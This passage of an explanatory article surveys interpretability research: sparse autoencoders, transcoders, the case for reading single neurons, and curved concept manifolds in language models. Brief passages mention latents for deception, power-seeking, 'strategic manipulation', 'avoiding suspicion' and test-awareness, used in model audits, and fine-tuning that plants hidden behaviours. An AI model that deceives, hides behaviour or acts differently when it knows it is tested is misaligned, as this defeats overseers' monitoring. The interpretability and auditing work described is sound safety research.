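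Studying neurons one at a time would not have revealed this latent. The neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and only one neuron in the network has any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, and an SAE trained on that network had a similar latent, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original. The latent is therefore more than an accident of one training run, and it also does well on detection and causal use.

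Arabic script is an unusually easy case because a computer can identify its characters automatically. To assess more typical latents, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median latent scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The comparison covered 162 latents and neurons from a very simple network, which left open whether the method would work on a useful one.

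### *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

The best-known latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and it responds weakly to similar landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation in each language. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Because it responds to the bridge in several scripts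 and in pictures, the latent is unlikely to stand for a particular word. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its maximum observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

One latent responds to errors in computer code, such as division by zero. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues increased its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they set its activation to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

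Another latent responds to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues activated it while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is relevant to the capacity for error because the rest of the network processed the code as if it involved addition when it did not.

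Steering at many times a latent's normal range shows what effects the direction can have, but ablation, which means switching the latent off, is more informative about what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels", and switched off each active latent in turn. The two latents that did most to make "sad" more likely relative to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Claude had apparently begun to infer John's mood by the middle of the network.

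Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that rarer concepts had their own latents only in larger dictionaries. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent if it appeared about once for every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of latents that are ever active. By this rule, isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion such latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

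Templeton and colleagues also found latents for deception, power-seeking and bias, and showed that changing them affects the model's output. They warned against reading too much into these findings, since a model can represent lies without telling them.

### Later variants

Researchers have since changed the design to correct particular faults. An L1 penalty makes latent activations too low, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues also changed the starting weights and the loss to reduce the number of dead latents, which never activate. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary from Templeton and colleagues were dead, compared with 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE that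 Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Matryoshka SAEs address another fault, which is that large dictionaries tend to lose general concepts to more specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for female words that stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a latent for that name. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, so the early latents have to stay general. The reconstruction is slightly worse, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that different training runs may still not reuse the same latents.

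Transcoders address a limit on what SAEs can show about computation. A researcher might find that, on one text, a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP layer helps to activate some latent after it. That does not establish what happens on other texts, because the connection passes through many neurons whose responses change with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a network to take the MLP layer's input and predict its output through sparse latents. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, an earlier latent *i* contributes directly to a later latent *j* on the same token by

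*ẑ*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*d*<sub>*i*</sub> · *e*<sub>*j*</sub>)

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the earlier latent's decoder direction and *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is the later latent's detector. Only *ẑ*<sub>*i*</sub> depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed connection that researchers can calculate once for all inputs. The gain did not make the latents harder to read: in a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

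### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Researchers now use SAEs to investigate specific behaviour, often alongside other methods. Anthropic used SAE latents in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview, reports that its researchers also used an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through that model. They gave its latents labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers also still use transcoders to trace computations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

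Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the usual procedure at Anthropic. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important latents that were active in it, such as one for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then monitor other conversations for the same latent, or include it in an attribution graph, a diagram of which parts of the model influence one another. The important latents are hard to find because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word.

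Der and colleagues averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one test, a small model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The strongest latents from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest from the averaged version were about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged latents were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because they lose details such as specific phrases.

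Labelling also remains a bottleneck, because an SAE produces numbered directions that a person or another model has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught its researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", and it presents a newer method that turns activations directly into text.

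## The view that single neurons are already readable units

Researchers who use SAEs or transcoders study a model through a second trained network. In October and November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this step is often unnecessary. They think that most of the neurons the field dismissed as polysemantic are readable. If so, the entries on a list of concepts could be parts that the network already has, and nobody would need to ask whether a training method had created them.

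### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current language models use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which has two lists of input weights instead of one. The first list produces a gate value, *g*, and the second produces a value *u*, known as the up-projection. If *h* is the residual stream, the neuron computes:

*g* = *w*<sub>gate</sub> · *h* and *u* = *w*<sub>up</sub> · *h*

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, followed by *h* → *h* + *a* *w*<sub>down</sub>

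SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* is 2 and about −5.7 when *u* is −2. If *g* is −3 and *u* is 2, the activation is only about −0.3 because the gate's value is close to zero.

A positive activation adds the neuron's output list, *w*<sub>down</sub>, to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Researchers call these the neuron's poles and often treat each as a separate part. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) explain why in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. When the gate is wide open, the activation is approximately *g* × *u*, which equals ¼[(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]. Activations are therefore strongly positive when the stream extends far along *w*<sub>up</sub> + *w*<sub>gate</sub>, and strongly negative when it extends far along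 the line of *w*<sub>up</sub> − *w*<sub>gate</sub>. These two lines are nearly at right angles, so the poles can respond to quite different things. A researcher who pooled them might call the neuron polysemantic even if each pole had a single meaning.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit, or set of connected neurons, in the same network that seemed to spread a car signal across a group of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons and later neurons could recover it.

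Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit. If the dog neurons were storing "car", some later neuron should combine them in the right proportions to recover it, and Cammarata reports that none does. The two researchers published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, and the layer appeared to be full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a network with fewer neurons will pack more unrelated things into each one, but the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts instead.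 For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for many specific kinds.

These results come from image classifiers, and a language model has far more to store. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found highly monosemantic neurons in language models whose MLP layers keep only their strongest activations, but it also traced, in one experiment, how compression produces polysemanticity. A shortage of neurons may therefore have different effects in language models and vision models.

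Bricken and colleagues showed with their one-neuron network that neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way this can happen, in which the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent one concept by being equally active and another by having opposite activations. The two concepts would not interfere with each other, but each neuron would help represent both. So even if Cammarata is right about the car circuit, it doesn't follow that neurons are readable, and researchers have to check the neurons themselves.

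### Recursive generalisation and the 90% estimate

Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these uses were unrelated, but each is a short step from another. Under superposition, by contrast, a network groups things because they rarely interfere, so knowing one of a neuron's uses reveals almost nothing about the others.

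Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by following a neuron through training. Cammarata did this with the original InceptionV1 design and found that even the least readable neurons were spreading into neighbouring concepts. But this finding depends on a judgement about which concepts are neighbours, since enough short steps can connect almost any two topics.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from cleaner neurons.

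Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only strong activations count, but a strict reader who included the weak ones might find three. An automated tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron because it examined only the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat". In smaller samples of strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one job, because it also covers neurons with three related jobs.

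### How much weak activations matter

Researchers could reasonably ignore weak activations if these had little effect on the model's output. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its range or below the 3rd.

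A small average rise in loss can hide a large effect on rare text. If a weak activation mattered for one token in a million, removing it would barely change the average, but an auditor might be looking for that token. Weak activations are also harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski automatically tested how well texts that activate one neuron or latent can be told apart from texts that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on the texts that activated them most strongly, but noticeably worse on texts drawn from the full range of activation.

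Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a very large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

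| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token.

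inneratom-ai also questions how far the result from Tigges and colleagues generalises. They left one block of the model untouched, the shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if researchers rank all the neurons together. The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are, because it sorts tokens before the neurons process them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and cautions that the result there may differ.

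These counts do not show that the neurons are unreadable. Even if a model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, each could still have one clear meaning, although a full explanation of that token would be too long for a person to read. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Modes and written descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also examined how many roles each neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drove its activations and which later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes, each representing one computational role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. As a baseline, they included random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures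 of neurons. If these divided into modes just as neatly, the result would not show that neurons are special.

They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each one in words. Given only the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activated the neuron. This is a fairly easy test. The description "Colorado" would score well even for a neuron that responded only to Denver, because random text rarely mentions either.

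In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues had a model predict the neuron's activation on each token from the description. They switched the neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then substituted the predicted activations. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the description captures much, but not all, of what the neuron does. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised the known examples.

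Another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), objects that such results depend on which texts the researchers use. Because safety researchers want to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, the post asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The agents used by Tigges and colleagues did write texts beyond the original collection, but they worked from the descriptions, so their texts are unlikely to reveal a response that the description leaves out.

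### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers can also interpret a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) did this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the lens to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

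The J-lens estimates how a small change to the stream at one layer typically affects the final layer. For many tokens, researchers calculate how much each number in the final stream would change if they slightly increased each number in the earlier stream. They average these rates into a single table, *J*. Multiplying a neuron's output list by *J*, and then by *U*, the model's own table for scoring next tokens, gives its typical effect on those scores:

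change in token scores ≈ *U* *J* *w*<sub>down</sub>

The positive pole makes the tokens with the highest scores more likely. The signs are reversed for the negative pole. The average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, got more reliable results largely by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

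Since each pole always adds the same list in the same direction, a pole whose list contained two unrelated concepts would add both at once. Shone and Dunlap found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which makes it easier to describe neurons from different layers in the same terms.

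The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The 1% figure is about what a neuron adds, and a neuron can add the same thing in response to several different inputs. The "John" neuron has a single function if promoting a name counts as one, but it does not distinguish the apostle from the software. The J-lens also describes every contribution in terms of tokens, so it works better for neurons that promote particular words than for neurons whose effects are hard to put into words.

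### Small circuits of neurons

Readable neurons are more useful if researchers can also see how they work together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, kept those with the largest effects and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. The kept neurons form a circuit, which is faithful if it preserves the preference by itself and complete if removing it makes the preference disappear.

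In a model with more than 450,000 neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, matching circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. First, researchers had examined the output of the MLP layer, which is the sum of its neurons' contributions and has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, researchers had used a noisy method to estimate each part's effect, and a better method closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. A circuit of neurons also avoids an SAE's reconstruction error.

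This result is compatible with the far higher counts from inneratom-ai, because choosing between "is" and "are" requires much less of a model than preserving its whole prediction. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps such as the state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

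*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of ten million prompts for groups of neurons that repeatedly mattered together, whereas Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. One group of six neurons makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The six lie in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. Most predictions after "an" barely changed when Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four others that are important for many kinds of prompt, but most changed substantially when they removed the six.

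Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, because the other five compensated. A researcher who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Each of these neurons may be readable, but the group is a better unit for explaining what the network does. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the predictions.

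Groups of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit, partly because their search examined only the last token of each prompt and would miss neurons that work together across several tokens.

### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

If neurons are already good units, a dictionary trained on the same layer might learn copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this often happens in transcoders. Many latents had a detector and a decoder direction that both closely matched those of a single neuron. These copies were a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they often accounted for about half or more of all latent activations.

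Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In most of their comparisons, the majority of latents shared by both transcoders were copies of neurons. Of about a million latents in one dictionary, only 22,000 appeared in both runs, close to the 20,480 poles in the original layer. This suggests that neurons account for much of what transcoders learn consistently across runs.

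However, transcoders represented some narrow concepts that neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and latents that detect particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best latent contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clean representation of red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such combinations.

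Researchers can also split neurons without training a dictionary. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with the words in the model's vocabulary. A neuron with one coherent meaning tends to match a few words very strongly, so they rotate the weights to find directions with this property. This method starts from neurons, but the units it finds may be smaller than a neuron.

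### Facts and hidden behaviour

Facts are still hard to capture in a list with one entry per neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They reply that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still read how the model recalls it. But to check whether a model had learned a particular fact, an inspector would have to work out which combination of neurons to examine, rather than look for a single one.

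In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are readable enough for safety work. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output lists worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model.

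Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. They used neurons to study unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Most methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

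## The view that concepts are curved shapes

A list of directions or neurons suits concepts that are either absent or present to some degree. Many ordinary concepts are instead positions or quantities, such as a date's place in the year, a colour's hue or the length of a line of text. Some researchers think networks represent these along manifolds, which are curved lines or surfaces in activation space. If so, a list with separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday could name every day correctly and still omit that Tuesday comes between the other two.

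### The circle of weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

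A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do any two unrelated concepts, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when two dimensions belong to one concept. They call a representation reducible if shifting and rotating its axes can split it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or never occur together, like two breeds of dog. Otherwise, the representation is irreducible.

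The weekday circle is irreducible by this definition. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at steps of about 51 degrees. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second, so the coordinates are not independent. Both are nonzero on six of the seven days, so they also occur together. Rotating the axes does not make the coordinates independent or stop them from occurring together. Real activations are noisier and meet the definition only to a degree, but the weekday and month groups both ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

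A circle also suggests a neat way to do calendar arithmetic. If a day is at angle θ, the day *b* days later is at

θ + *b* × 360°/7

For "three days after Monday", the network would rotate Monday's position by about 154 degrees and arrive at Thursday. The same rotation would take Saturday to Tuesday, without any special rule for the end of the week. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do use circles this way.

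Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle when they answer such questions. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The circle therefore represents the starting day, but the experiment did not establish that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle.

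Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model gave the month corresponding to that sum about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction made the model output the number 14, or sometimes 114. The answer's position on the month circle became readable only several layers after the addition.

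The month circle holds the question's starting month and later the answer, while the calculation happens elsewhere. The sum also lies on circles, rather than being represented by on-off items. These circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 4 and 14 share a position on the circle with period 10.

### How Claude counts characters

The best evidence that a model computes with curved shapes comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. A language model receives tokens with no lengths attached, so it has to learn the length of each token, count the characters since the last line break, compare the total with the usual width, and work out whether the next word fits. In the study's main example, lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum",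 needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A probe that uses only a single straight line also predicts the count very well, with an *R*² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). A researcher who saw only the probe's result could have concluded that the model represents the count as one direction.

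A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. A straight line would either crowd the 150 counts together or require some very large activations, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

The team had found the curve through latents. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten follow the character count, each active over one range of it. For example, one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. Adding up all ten reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks.

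### Rotating one curve against another

The model stores the line width on a second curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. To calculate how much room is left, it has to compare the values on the two curves. Attention layers do this with components called heads. A head takes the dot product of a list of numbers computed from the current token and a list computed from each earlier token, then copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest dot products.

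A simplified version with circles shows how a head can make the comparison. Suppose a count of *i* characters is at angle *i*φ and a width of *k* characters is at angle *k*φ, both at distance 1 from the centre. If the head rotates the count by δφ, the dot product is

cos((*k* − *i* − δ)φ)

This is highest when *k* − *i* = δ, that is, when exactly δ characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width because only the difference matters. This would not work if the numbers lay on a straight line. A count of 40 and a width of 50 give a product of 2,000, and so do a count of 20 and a width of 100, but 10 characters remain in the first case and 80 in the second.

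The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align them in this way. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head alone produces similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum differs between such cases.

Later layers represent the space remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not in 91% of pairs.

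Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that represent the character count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and the model changed its decision about "aluminum" to match the new count.

They then used these findings to construct a "visual illusion" for the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that record changes to computer code they attend to the symbol "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the length of the line, drew the heads' attention and badly disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a much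 larger effect were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. The researchers could make the model get a length wrong by interfering with the specific heads that measure it, which is good evidence of a capacity for error.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the task with probes and interventions alone. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, and they learned what to look for by studying the latents. But describing the calculation through latents alone breaks it into many small pieces and interactions, a burden they call a "complexity tax". Although the curves give a shorter description of the same process, Gurnee and colleagues do not conclude that latents are wrong.

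### How latents tile a curve

Few manifolds have been studied this closely, so it matters whether researchers can recognise one from latents alone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broader version of the linear representation hypothesis. In this version, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, and a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

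An SAE could represent a manifold in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold and works like a set of coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers a separate stretch, as if the weekday circle had one latent per day. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

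They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined manifolds for days, years, colours and temperatures, among others. For each manifold they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. If an SAE had captured a three-dimensional manifold, about three latents would have been enough. Adding latents kept improving the explanation well beyond that point, which is a sign of dilution. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit and others that carried information about the decade, so identifying 1987 would require both kinds.

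Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should interpret latents in groups. The texts that activate a single latent show only one stretch of a curve and don't indicate that the curve continues. Someone who labels the latent from those texts may invent a concept that the network does not treat as separate. Strengthening that latent alone can also push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

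Finding the groups is difficult. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but latents for distant stretches of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents that were active together, or that excluded one another, more than their individual frequencies would explain. This recovered the manifolds for colour and temperature without labelled data. It also found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

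Another option is to build the groups into the dictionary from the start. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do this with block-sparse featurizers, which sort directions into blocks. Only a few blocks can be active for any input, but an active block can use all its directions at once. One block could hold a whole circle, with the coordinates inside the block giving the position on the circle. In vision models, all three versions they tried described activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions did. The concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. In one block for faces, the eyes and the nose occupied different regions.

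### Steering along a curve

If a model uses a manifold, moving an activation along it should change the model's behaviour in an orderly way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, near the model's output, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

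On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the days. This makes sense because a straight line between distant points on a circle cuts through the middle, where ordinary activations rarely lie. The curved paths scored on average 2.8 times better on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones.

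Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the *R*² was 0.77 against 0.42. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for curved steering when they shifted the mean of a model's predicted distribution.

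Smooth steering does not prove that the points between two days mean anything to the model, because the researchers drew that part of the curve themselves. Engels and colleagues had offered some evidence that they do, since "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked more closely at Llama-3.1-8B and found little to support this:

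- Steering at layer 2 changed behaviour in steps, with little effect near each day and a rapid change between days. The smooth transitions appeared only when they steered close to the output.
- The time of day moved activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved them about as far.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
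- When a sentence was unsure between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, and not around it towards the other day.

They also examined tens of thousands of web page excerpts. After they removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters.

The weekday circle therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. A list of seven entries would lose the order of the days but little else. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, and they have not yet run these tests on a continuous quantity such as colour. Their sensitivity test also assumes that small changes to a model's normal activations have little effect, which researchers have not firmly established.

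### Rebuilding the shapes from a list

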